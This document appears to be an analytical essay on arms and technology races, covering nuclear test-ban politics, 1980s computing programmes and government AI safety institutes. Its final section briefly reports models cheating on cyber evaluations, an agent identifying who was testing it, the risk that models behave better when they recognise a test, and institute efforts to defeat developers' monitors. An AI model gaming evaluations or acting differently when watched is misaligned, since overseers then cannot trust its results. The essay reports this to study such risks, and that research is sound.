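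In *Debate on a comprehensive nuclear weapons test ban* (1983), Hugh DeWitt, who had worked as a physicist at Livermore for 26 years, accuses the weapons laboratories of lobbying to keep testing. He describes three occasions when weapons scientists influenced presidents. On one of these occasions, in 1957, Teller and Lawrence told Eisenhower that the Soviet Union could cheat on a moratorium and that more tests would produce "clean" bombs, almost free of fallout, within seven years. DeWitt notes that the United States still had none in 1983.

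DeWitt also blames the laboratories, partly because of studies of decoupling, for continued underground testing after 1963. This goes a little too far. Latter worked at RAND and Romney for the Air Force, and the two governments had not agreed on inspections. Kennedy also wanted more than the two-thirds of the Senate needed to ratify a treaty, and a comprehensive ban did not have even that much support.

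The laboratories helped to shape the conditions attached to the limited treaty. Livermore's director urged the Senate to reject it, and the director of Los Alamos supported it only if the government ran a vigorous programme of underground tests. The military chiefs demanded the same, along with modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring. Kennedy agreed. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that this came "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". The concessions guaranteed the laboratories' future under a treaty meant to restrain the arms race.

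DeWitt's strongest example dates from 1978. President Jimmy Carter had reopened talks on a comprehensive test ban in 1977, and an agreement seemed close. His energy secretary, James Schlesinger, took the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore to see Carter, and according to DeWitt progress stopped after the visit. Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos director, later said, "We influenced Carter with facts". Agnew had some reason to exaggerate his importance, and relations with the Soviet Union soon worsened for other reasons, including its invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Still, his account is much better evidence of lobbying than the fact that the laboratories stood to gain.

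The laboratories had a great deal to gain from continued testing. The general in charge of the weapons programme told a congressional subcommittee that it was like a corporation with 35,000 employees and a "product line" of warheads. He wanted more researchers and more underground tests. Livermore alone had over 7,000 employees. In 1982 Teller promoted a new class of weapons to President Ronald Reagan, including an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. DeWitt feared that such projects would rule out a test ban for years, since nobody could develop the weapons without tests.

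DeWitt considered his colleagues honest. Many sincerely believed that their weapons prevented war, and he trusted them to reject false claims that the Soviet Union had broken an earlier treaty. An organisation can prolong a race even if everyone in it acts in good faith, because people who think the race is necessary are more likely to take jobs there.

### The technical case for testing

The laboratories' main argument was that warheads would become less reliable without tests. Components degrade, and suppliers change their products or go out of business. The article opposing DeWitt's adds that the people who judge whether a weapon works regularly saw tests contradict their calculations during development. Without tests, they would lose this check on their judgement, and others would eventually stop trusting them.

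DeWitt replied that if small changes in materials could ruin a warhead, its designers had made it too delicate because they had never expected testing to end. The laboratories partly agreed. By 1993, they were arguing that a test ban would harm American warheads more than the heavier Russian ones, because American designers had gotten so much explosive power out of so little weight.

A ban could also favour whichever side prepared more thoroughly to break it. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union abandoned the moratorium and began its largest series of tests ever, which it had clearly been planning for some time. A panel under Bethe concluded that the tests had brought large gains and that much of the preliminary research was done during the moratorium. The American government had not even let Los Alamos and Livermore buy cable, in case this looked like preparation for a test.

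Better seismometers would not have detected preparations for a test, because those preparations don't shake the ground. A test ban restrained only the most visible part of weapons research. This supports the laboratories' demand to stay ready, but not necessarily to continue testing.

Some tests could make weapons safer. In 1966, an American bomber collided with its refuelling tanker over Spain, and the conventional explosives in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground. There was no nuclear explosion, but plutonium spread over the fields, and 1,600 servicemen spent almost three months cleaning up. Explosives that are harder to set off by accident reduce this danger, and the laboratories wanted tests to help them add these to the Navy's missile warheads. A test ban could therefore dampen the race but also delay some safety improvements.

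### The bargain of 1993

In October 1992 Congress passed a law that suspended American nuclear tests for nine months. The law then allowed up to 15 tests to fix specific problems with safety or reliability, and required testing to end by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped. In spring 1993 the laboratories asked for all 15, with six for Livermore, six for Los Alamos and three for Britain. The even split between Livermore and Los Alamos makes it hard to believe that technical need alone determined the list.

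von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, gives a first-hand account of what happened next. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who opposed testing, was one of four outsiders at a meeting to advise the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary. Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, joined him in questioning the technical case. The law allowed a safety test only if it added a specific new feature to an existing warhead. The only such feature that the laboratories proposed was the safer explosive for the Navy's missiles, which the Navy did not want because it could make the warheads heavier and shorten the missiles' range.

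The laboratories' account of the tests' purpose is broader. George Miller, then one of Livermore's associate directors, told von Hippel in 2019 that the tests included a confidence test for each type of weapon in the stockpile. Others would have helped make warheads easier to manufacture and less sensitive to small faults, filled gaps in basic physics and improved understanding of weapons that other countries might build. These are reasonable scientific goals, but most did not meet the conditions in the law.

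Von Hippel recalls that when O'Leary seemed unconvinced, the director of Sandia suggested in effect that the laboratories could accept her view if they got "as much funding for not testing". President Bill Clinton sided with O'Leary against his defense secretary, his secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and extended the testing moratorium that July. His staff then made sure the weapons programme got at least $3.6 billion a year, and the laboratories had great freedom in how to spend it.

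The result was the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which studies warheads through computer simulations and experiments without nuclear explosions. Its most expensive early project was the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, a $3.5 billion set of 192 lasers that compress tiny pellets of fusion fuel. In 2019, von Hippel noted that the facility had not yet produced more energy than its lasers delivered, though it did in 2022. He thinks the facility mattered more as a way to sustain Livermore, which some officials considered redundant after the Cold War. He considers the investment in computers more successful because researchers could check their simulations against experiments.

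The laboratories have since certified every type of warhead as safe and reliable without a nuclear test. In 2008 they also gave up on replacing the existing warheads with more robust designs. By then most experts in the weapons programme thought they understood the old ones well enough. This suggests that the earlier warnings were too pessimistic, but does not prove it, because nobody has exploded one of the warheads to check and the laboratories now receive money for showing that they can manage without tests.

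The bargain was expensive. By 2019, annual spending on the weapons programme was well above its Cold War level, even though the number of operational weapons had fallen by about 80 percent since the war ended. Von Hippel thinks it unfair to blame stewardship alone, and also points to poor management and to the profit-seeking companies that now run the laboratories. Even so, the episode suggests that a government can pay an institution that depends on a race to do something else, and that the institution's leaders may then stop objecting.

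The money did not get Clinton a ratified treaty. The physicist Sidney Drell, one of the outsiders at O'Leary's meeting, had favoured carrying out the tests because he thought the Senate would not ratify a treaty without the laboratory directors' support. The United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but three years later the Senate rejected it, with less than a majority in favour. Opponents had doubts about untested warheads and feared that other countries would cheat. Republican leaders had also gathered votes against the treaty before its supporters could organise.

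### Sharing safety and security methods with Moscow

The two sides sometimes shared what they knew but did not always believe each other. In March 1960, Soviet scientists exploded 660 tons of TNT underground and reported that the seismic waves were as strong as those from a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Nevada. This was an early clue that the same explosion produces stronger signals in some places than in others. Latter refused to accept the report because it lacked supporting details, though modern measurements suggest that it was right.

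Scientists could be more flexible than their governments. In 1962, three Americans and three Soviets at an unofficial conference in London proposed sealed automatic stations, or "black boxes", that could record earthquakes inside each country without foreign staff. Both governments took up the idea and exchanged data on possible sites, but they failed to agree on how many stations to install. The United States wanted at least seven in the Soviet Union, which would accept only three.

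Locks on nuclear weapons are relatively safe to share, because they do not make a warhead more powerful and so give a rival little military advantage. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with coded locks, known as permissive action links, to prevent unauthorised use. American officials discussed the locks in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. The locks still carry some danger of risk compensation, since a government that trusts them may be willing to station weapons in more places.

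In the 1990s, US Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary launched a programme in which American nuclear laboratories helped Russian ones protect their nuclear materials. Weapons scientists suited this work because they understood the materials and the need for secrecy. But the programme began after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so it is better evidence that laboratories can cooperate after a race has eased than that their cooperation helps to ease one. Its main benefit was probably to reduce the risk of theft.

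Personal contacts had limits too. In September 1993, von Hippel learned that China was preparing a test. Through an intermediary, he emailed Hu Side, the head of China's weapons laboratory, whom he knew from arms control meetings. China tested anyway in October. Clinton had threatened to prepare for new American tests if another country broke the moratorium, but he did not resume testing. China carried out its last announced test in July 1996, shortly before the treaty opened for signature.

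### The moratorium in 2026

The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, and the major nuclear powers still observe a moratorium. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by the head of a group that supports the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, no country was openly violating it in October. The treaty has 179 ratifications, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. But it is not formally in force because nine countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

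In October 2025, President Donald Trump said that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lederer (2026), in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, reported that Russia had also threatened to test, and that the UN's disarmament chief feared reciprocal tests and an arms race. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, found that specialists agreed that full American tests would lead other countries to test and give them a chance to catch up. The United States carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear explosions, so it has less to learn from new ones than other countries do. A panel under Bethe made this argument in 1958, warning that continued testing would erode the American lead.

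The current dispute is about cavity decoupling, a way of muffling a test. In February 2026, an American official accused China of carrying out a muffled test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. China denied this and called the accusation a pretext for American tests. The head of the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network confirmed that the network detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, but these events were far below that level, so its data could not establish their cause. Liang reports that a Norwegian seismology foundation also found a signal but could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

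Decoupling would make such a test very hard to identify. If a cavity in hard rock reduced the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, a 300-ton explosion would look like one of 8 to 15 tons. According to Rudaw, the organisation's head has acknowledged that his confidence drops sharply below 500 tons. That limit is still a great improvement on the five kilotons that the Conference of Experts hoped for, and explosions small enough to escape detection are less useful for developing weapons.

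The American weapons programme is still trying to improve the detection of decoupled nuclear tests. NNSA (2026), an announcement by the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, describes an experiment on 30 September in which researchers set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel and measured ground movement, sound, electromagnetic signals and traces of gas. The announcement presents the work as proof that "America will never be outmatched". If the results stay secret, they may help the United States accuse other countries of testing without helping anyone else check the accusation.

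### When governments used what they knew

Better monitoring can end a race only if both sides would rather stop together than continue together. For much of the Cold War, at least one side may not have preferred to stop. In August 1985, Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to join him. DeWitt cites seismologists who said that outsiders could by then detect and identify Soviet explosions as small as one or two kilotons. The Reagan administration continued testing, and Gorbachev ended his moratorium after about a year and a half under pressure from his military.

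The politics then changed for reasons that had little to do with seismology. In February 1989, radioactive gas escaped from an underground test in Kazakhstan, and public protests forced the Soviet Union to close its main test site. Gorbachev announced another moratorium in October 1991. Members of both parties in the US Congress responded with the law that set a deadline for ending American tests, and the next president wanted a treaty. The research finally had a use, and in the early 1990s ARPA spent most of its remaining seismic budget on a prototype of the data centre that would process the treaty's monitoring data.

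Seismic research could not create the political opportunity for a test ban in the 1990s, but it helped governments take it. Without decades of that research, they would have had to negotiate with the same uncertainty about telling explosions from earthquakes that had damaged the talks in 1959. This is an argument for funding verification research long before anyone wants to use it, since leaders can change much faster than a new science can develop.

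A treaty can also limit how its monitors may act on what they know. The test ban treaty would let inspectors visit the area around Lop Nur at short notice to look for evidence of an explosion, but only after it enters into force, which cannot happen until the United States and China both ratify it.

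## Did government computing programmes set off a race in the 1980s?

The computing programmes of the 1980s are easier to follow from the beginning than the nuclear arms race, which was well under way before anyone studied how to monitor a test ban. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would imitate human reasoning. By early 1984, the United States, Britain and the European Community had all approved large research programmes of their own, and people promoting them cited the Japanese project.

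The Fifth Generation project planned to combine many parallel processors with logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. It had no military aims and planned no commercial products.

### Four replies in under three years

| Programme | Dates | Money | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (United States) | Chartered August 1982, research began in late 1983 | $50–100 million a year planned | Member companies |
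| Alvey (Britain) | Committee reported October 1982, programme began in 1983 | £350 million over five years | Government £200 million, industry £150 million |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | First proposal September 1982, Congress approved it in December 1983 | About $600 million planned for the first five years | DARPA |
| ESPRIT (European Community) | Ministers adopted the first phase in February 1984 | About £900 million | The Community, normally half of each project, and participants |

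Japan's Fifth Generation project started only in 1982. By that October, MCC had its charter, the Alvey committee had reported and DARPA had a first draft of its plan, so none of these programmes began as a response to Japanese results. Warren (1982) was already discussing foreign reactions to the project in *A View Of The Fifth Generation and Its Impact*.

### DARPA and the Japanese threat

The idea behind the Strategic Computing programme was older than the Japanese announcement. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, traces the idea to Robert Kahn, who took over the agency's computing office in 1979. Kahn thought that budget cuts in the 1970s had left university computer science badly short of money, and that recent advances in chips, computer design and AI were ready for use. He took his idea to DARPA's director, Robert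 Cooper, in autumn 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its project.

In September 1982, Kahn asked for $648 million to $730 million over six years and gave competition with Japan as the reason. In his next version, in May 1983, he named the Soviet Union as the rival instead. The executive summary of DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan published that October, does not mention Japan and concentrates on military uses. The named rival changed, but all three versions proposed work on chips, computer design and AI. This suggests that competition with Japan was more an argument for the programme than its original purpose.

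The threat of Japanese competition was an effective argument in Congress. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take the lead in AI. Feigenbaum, whose research DARPA had long supported, repeated the warning to a House committee. In April 1983 a senior congressional aide told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year of the Strategic Computing programme.

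Cooper and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind the United States and were taking the wrong technical approach. Cooper used the threat anyway. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told the historians, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to gather material for this argument. Without the Fifth Generation project, DARPA would probably still have expanded its computing research, but with less money or more slowly.

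### Motives in Britain, Europe and American industry

Britain's programme had the most direct link to Japan. John Alvey, a research director at British Telecom, led the committee that designed it. His *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (1983) says the government set up the committee in response to the Japanese project. Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) gives the split of the programme's £350 million between government and industry. According to the University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018), by one of the programme's official evaluators, the programme was still the largest British one of its kind.

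But Britain also had domestic problems to solve. The Scientist's *Alvey Provides Model for Collaboration* reports that quarrels between government departments, and hostility between university and industrial researchers, had held back earlier efforts. Keliher's *Policy-making in information technology* (1987) examined why a government that advocated leaving industry to the market paid for the programme. A foreign threat may have made this spending easier to defend.

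Historians and participants disagree about the origins of ESPRIT. According to the *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, the Tokyo conference where Japan presented its plans convinced European delegations that Japan organised industrial research better than they did, and the European Commission created ESPRIT in response. The report comes from the Japanese project's own archive and may exaggerate the project's influence. *Business Forums and Industrial Policy*, which draws on the papers of the European industry commissioner Étienne Davignon, instead emphasises a forum of business leaders he recruited, which was inspired by an American business group.

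European industry was also struggling. Tedium (2021) quotes a 1984 document that describes it as "battered by recession", and puts ESPRIT's budget at £900 million. CVCE's *Technologies de l'information* reports that the official in charge of ESPRIT wanted to catch up with both Japan and the United States. Each project had to include companies from at least two member states, according to CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988*. This requirement would have helped to build a European industry regardless of what Japan was doing.

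Britain did not treat the European effort as an emergency. Documents listed by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation show that a British minister argued in February 1984 for a ceiling on the Community's research budget, while his government was paying for the Alvey computing programme at home.

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a consortium of American companies, not a public research institution. It was chartered in August 1982, according to Lundstrom's *An overview of MCC and its Research*. William Norris, the chairman of the computer maker Control Data, recruited its members by reminding them of the Fifth Generation project. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete?* suggests that he needed the threat to overcome their reluctance to share information. Many of the companies were wary of government money, but Congress helped in 1984 by cutting the damages that such consortia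 could face under competition law by two thirds.

The alarm did not last. By 1986, MCC's objectives no longer included "beating Japan", according to *A review of progress at MCC* (Fischetti, 1986).

### What Japan's openness achieved

Japan had invited other countries to take part. A British delegation attended the Tokyo conference in October 1981 and explored working together, but British officials thought this would be possible only in narrow areas. Contacts continued, and in 1985 a minister told Parliament that managers of the Japanese project had just toured Britain, in return for a visit by a group from Alvey (Hansard, 1985).

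This openness did not prevent alarm, and the conference probably helped spread it. In 1981, Japan could show foreign visitors how ambitious the project was but not whether it would work. Some American researchers welcomed the alarm. According to a paper from around 1984 that the Nautilus Institute (2012) put online, "the Japanese may have done a great service" because their projects had drawn attention to the need for faster progress.

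Openness let Cooper and Kahn discover that Japan was behind. In the models of Armstrong and colleagues, competitors act on what they know about each other. But in the United States, the officials who knew the most about Japan were asking for money from legislators who knew much less, and those officials had little reason to correct the legislators.

Congress had some reason to worry. Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in memory chips, a neighbouring industry, and legislators feared that computers would be next. They had no Japanese results in AI to react to.

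### What the programmes promised and delivered

The Fifth Generation project contributed to logic programming for parallel computers but failed commercially. Strategic Computing spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, according to DARPA's accounts. Readers can use Roland and Shiman's history to compare the programme's main goals with what happened.

| Goal in 1983 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A vehicle that could drive itself 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | DARPA cancelled it. University successors fell short of the goal but far outperformed the vehicles of 1983. |
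| A computer assistant for combat pilots | DARPA cancelled it after it had produced some useful parts. |
| A system to help naval commanders plan battles | The navy got two useful planning and analysis systems. |
| Computers that understand speech and written language | Researchers met or exceeded the goals. |
| General-purpose expert systems, which apply human experts' rules to new problems | Researchers could not combine the necessary abilities in one system. |

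The vehicle's expert system shows how ambitious the plan was. It needed about 6,500 rules and had to apply rules 7,000 times a second, while existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied them 50 to 100 times a second.

By the late 1980s, DARPA had quietly given up on machine intelligence as the programme's goal and turned to building faster computers. Roland and Shiman suspect that the original plan was "a triumph of packaging over substance", but they think DARPA spent the money at least as well as most government research programmes did. One planning tool reportedly saved enough money in the 1991 Gulf War to justify all the programme's spending on AI.

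Kahn and his colleagues also overlooked the personal computer. Companies competing in that market eventually spent far more on research than DARPA did on Strategic Computing, and they took computing in directions the programme's planners had not imagined. A government that reacts to a rival's plan can copy the rival's mistakes about which technologies will matter.

### Sharing research to compete with Japan

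Japanese producers' growing share of the chip market was a more immediate threat to American chip makers than the Fifth Generation project. In 1987, 14 American companies formed a research consortium called SEMATECH to develop better ways to manufacture chips. The US government, through DARPA, paid just under half of the consortium's budget of roughly $200 million a year.

Japan's joint chip research in the late 1970s partly inspired the SEMATECH consortium, according to Flamm and Wang in *SEMATECH Revisited*. SEMATECH admitted only American-owned companies. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese company with an American subsidiary, although accounts differ on whether this was NEC or Hitachi. At first, manufacturers that developed equipment with SEMATECH's help also had to wait a year before selling it to non-members.

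Shared research could have changed members' own spending in either direction. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compare two explanations for the consortium:

- **Commitment.** Companies neglect research that also helps their competitors. By joining, they commit to paying for more of it, so their total spending rises.
- **Sharing.** Companies had been doing the same research separately. If 14 companies each planned to spend $1 million testing the same machine, one shared test would save them $13 million.

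Irwin and Klenow used financial data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 American semiconductor companies, including six of SEMATECH's 14 original members. Members spent an average of 10.5 percent of their sales on R&D before 1988 and 11.4 percent afterwards, while the average for non-members rose from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

Part of that difference might come from new companies entering the industry. Irwin and Klenow therefore adjusted for each company's usual level of spending, its spending in the previous year, its age, and industry-wide conditions each year. They found that membership lowered R&D by 1 to 1.8 percent of sales.

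To turn this into dollars, Irwin and Klenow applied a value of 1.4 percent to the $20.7 billion in 1991 sales by the members in their sample. This gives a cut of about $300 million a year from what members would otherwise have spent, or 9 percent of R&D by all the companies in the sample. The figure includes members' payments to SEMATECH. They conclude that sharing explains the consortium better than commitment does.

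### How reliable is the estimate?

The method measures only the difference between members and non-members. If SEMATECH led non-members to spend more on research, perhaps because they feared falling behind, members would seem to have cut their research even if they had not. Companies also chose whether to join, and Irwin and Klenow's adjustments remove lasting differences between companies but not changes that would have happened around 1988 anyway.

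The sample also leaves out most of the original members, including IBM and AT&T, because it covers only companies whose main business was semiconductors. Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 members about their spending, but only five answered. Three reported no effect and two reported a cut.

The fall in R&D as a share of sales could also reflect growth in sales. Irwin and Klenow got similar results when they measured R&D against companies' assets, so sales growth is less likely to explain the whole effect. Flamm and Wang describe the effect as only marginally significant, which seems harsh because the main estimates are at least 2.6 times their standard errors.

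Flamm and Wang's more important objection is that a fall in spending does not show why companies joined. Companies that commit to joint research may spend less if little of their knowledge would have reached competitors anyway. Sharing can also make them spend more. Suppose two companies each need $30 million of basic research before they can start a $20 million project of their own, which would earn $45 million. Neither would start alone, because it would spend $50 million to earn $45 million. If they share the basic research, each spends $35 million and makes a profit, so their combined spending rises from zero to $70 million.

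Savings may also attract new companies, whose research would offset some of the cut. That would work against a government hoping to calm a race by sharing research.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not show that SEMATECH slowed anything down. If sharing explains the cut, members learned as much as before for less money, which left them better able to compete with Japan. Irwin and Klenow found that members' profits rose relative to those of non-members, but their estimates of the effect on productivity were too imprecise to be useful. American chip makers recovered, but a cheaper dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors may explain most of the recovery.

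SEMATECH is better evidence than the Fifth Generation project that programmes imitated one another. Japan's joint research helped inspire SEMATECH, and Flamm and Wang report that SEMATECH in turn greatly influenced new Japanese consortia in the mid-1990s. In both cases, the response was to organisations that had been working for years, not just to an announcement.

But in 1995, the consortium decided to work with foreign companies on technology for larger silicon wafers. Its government funding ended in 1996, and its members then contributed more than before. By the early 2000s, five of the 13 members of its successor, International SEMATECH, were foreign. An institution that governments create to beat foreign rivals can therefore end up working with them, at least where the companies share technical problems and the government no longer pays.

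### What lasted

Much of the lasting benefit came from people and shared facilities. DARPA's MOSIS service, which began before Strategic Computing and later became part of it, let university researchers send in chip designs electronically and get back working chips. In an early trial, students had their own chips within weeks. Alvey won praise for attracting leading scientists back to Britain. The computer science institute that Sweden founded in 1985, in response to the Japanese project's institute, still does research.

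DARPA's money also helped make massively parallel computers practical. Thinking Machines, the best-known company that built them, later gave up making hardware. Roland and Shiman report that some blamed DARPA for shielding the company from the market for too long. Speech recognition programs later found commercial users.

Strategic Computing's main omission was networking. DARPA had built the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, but left networks out of the programme until the late 1980s. By then, the National Science Foundation had taken the lead in government support for them. In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, Bowen points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support.

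Europe's way of organising research outlasted its original worry about Japan. The Scientist's *Esprit Funds 2nd Phase of Work* reports a second phase of ESPRIT with a budget of $2 billion over five years. Duarte traces European funding for information technology from ESPRIT to Horizon 2020, the European Union research programme that began in 2014, about two decades after Japan's Fifth Generation project ended.

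### Whether this was a race

The contest to build a fifth-generation computer was a weak example of a technology race. Many people in the early 1980s believed that the first country to build intelligent machines would win a large extra reward. This belief created some pressure to race, as Congress wanted DARPA to spend more because of Japan. But nobody built the machines, and a country that had ignored the Japanese project would probably have lost little. The competition in memory chips fits the definition better, because companies that fell behind lost the sales that would have paid for their next generation of products.

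Neither contest provides much evidence about whether rivals cut corners on safety. A slow computer or a faulty memory chip mostly harmed its maker and customers, so there were few precautions against a shared disaster for competitors to abandon.

Military uses were the exception. DARPA's plan gives defence against nuclear missiles as an example of a task where people might have to rely almost completely on automated systems, because there would be so little time to react. The group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility feared that the programme would lead to weapons that would kill without a human decision. In a Senate hearing on missile defence, Cooper argued with two senators about whether a president would have time to approve its use. Strategic Computing never produced the weapons its critics feared, probably in large part because of its failures in computer vision and expert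 systems.

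## Do government AI safety institutes ease the pressure to cut corners?

Unlike the computer makers of the 1980s, companies that build the most capable AI systems have a lot of safety work they could neglect. Since 2023, Britain and at least ten other countries have set up institutes to study the dangers of these systems, and the institutes give away much of what they learn.

### Why companies underfund shared safety work

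Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, explain the problem using the economic concept of a public good, something that everyone can use without leaving less for others, such as a stable climate. Much safety knowledge becomes a public good once somebody publishes it. The company that did the research pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for another to pay.

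Suppose a better way to test whether an AI system is deceiving its users would cost $10 million to develop and would save each of five companies $4 million. The test is worth $20 million to the industry, but no company would pay for it alone. If it cost $3 million, any of the five could develop it alone and still save $1 million.

Competition widens the gap. If every dollar a rival saves costs the developer ten cents in lost business, helping four rivals costs it $1.6 million. Its net benefit falls to $2.4 million, so even the $3 million test is no longer worth developing and sharing. The developer could keep the test secret, but then its rivals would have to repeat the work or do without.

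Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, also blames large upfront costs and a race for market share, which pushes research budgets away from safety. A serious accident at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, so the careless company would bear only part of that damage too. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks an insurer jointly owned by the main developers could correct some of these incentives. He expects such an insurer to form only after governments require insurance for catastrophic risks.

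Askell and colleagues point out that customers usually cannot tell how safe a complex AI system is, so they cannot reward a company for making it safer. Accidents can also hurt people who never bought the product, much as a car with bad brakes can hit a pedestrian. Research that produces trustworthy test results could help customers choose, but it would do less to protect people who aren't customers.

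AI companies publish safety research, partly for their reputations and partly because many of their employees care about it. The theory predicts that they do too little, but not by how much, and nobody has a good estimate.

### What a public institute can supply

A public institute does not have to sell anything, so it can pay for work that helps everyone. In April 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, software that anyone can use to test language models. The institute has since added tools for reading long records of what AI agents did, and for experiments on "control", which means preventing an AI system from doing damage even if it tries to. It also helps fund outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In February 2026, its Alignment Project announced grants for 60 projects and total funding of £27 million.

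The institute has tried to defeat the internal monitors that several developers use to watch their own AI systems. This would be hard for any company to do, because developers would be reluctant to let a competitor try.

Public testers also have less reason than a developer to make its product look good, although their results can still be wrong. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. It also found that measured capability changes when testers let a model use more computing power. In another experiment, an AI agent inside a closed test environment identified the organisation testing it and one of the human operators. A model that can recognise a test might behave better during it than afterwards.

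Governments can use the institutes to discuss technical matters with each other. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. In 2026, the British institute agreed to work more closely with Germany and Australia.

### The institutes in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute has the most money and the longest public record of the government institutes. It describes its job as studying the capabilities and effects of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. By the end of 2025, it had studied more than 30 leading systems. The government promised it £120 million in October 2026 on top of its budget of about £66 million a year, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

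Britain's institute has no power to make companies do anything. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that it is not a regulator. Companies cooperate voluntarily, so the institute has no guarantee of seeing a model before release, hearing about accidents or getting its way when it disagrees with a company about safety. The committee wants legal powers to obtain access and to restrict or halt deployment. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) warns that the institute's access to unreleased models is already under threat.

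Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Department of Commerce created it in June 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress had provided up to $10 million in 2024. The department gave CAISI competitive as well as protective duties. It made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing and told it to assess foreign AI systems, guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

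Nine countries and the European Union, but not China, founded an international network of institutes in November 2024. The members compare methods and run joint tests, and they met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice. The network cannot give orders to companies, but one member, the EU, has an unusual power under its AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them.

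China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in February 2025 and links existing universities, laboratories and policy institutes, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. At first it mostly represented China in international discussions, so it resembles the diplomatic side of the British institute more than the testing teams.

The British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in 2025, the American one dropped the word, and their network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Much of the technical work continued under the new names, but governments now prefer to justify it on grounds of national security or science.

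### From published research to changed releases

An institute can dampen the race only if developers use its research, they change their products or release dates as a result, and their competitors then have less reason to hurry. There is less evidence for each of these steps than for the one before it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the British institute's testing tools, but these non-profits are not competing to develop AI. The institute also has research agreements with developers including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which show that the developers are interested in its work but not that they use it.

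The best evidence that developers use the institutes' findings is that they fix the flaws reported to them. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in leading models before their release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. The British institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's safeguards, some of which led to engineering changes.

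These repairs made the products safer, but they are little evidence of whether institutes ease racing pressure, because a repair that takes a day puts a company almost no further behind its rivals. A company accepting a delay of months because of an institute's findings would be better evidence. No such case is well documented, although one could have happened in private.

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, shows why such a case would be hard to recognise. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the British institute tested a version of the model from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI released the model about a week later and rated its cyber risk "Critical", the highest level on the company's own scale. The institute published its report on 1 December and said its results supported the rating. OpenAI may have used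 the results before the release, but they agreed with what it already thought. In a statement about an upcoming Astra model, OpenAI attributes its extra testing of safeguards to its own preliminary evaluations.

Nobody has measured whether the institutes reduce racing pressure. Researchers could compare how long companies spend testing models that an institute examines with how long they spend testing other models. But companies choose which models to hand over, and they may hand over the ones they were already worried about. To avoid this bias, researchers would need cases where an institute did not examine a model for some unrelated reason, such as a shortage of testers.

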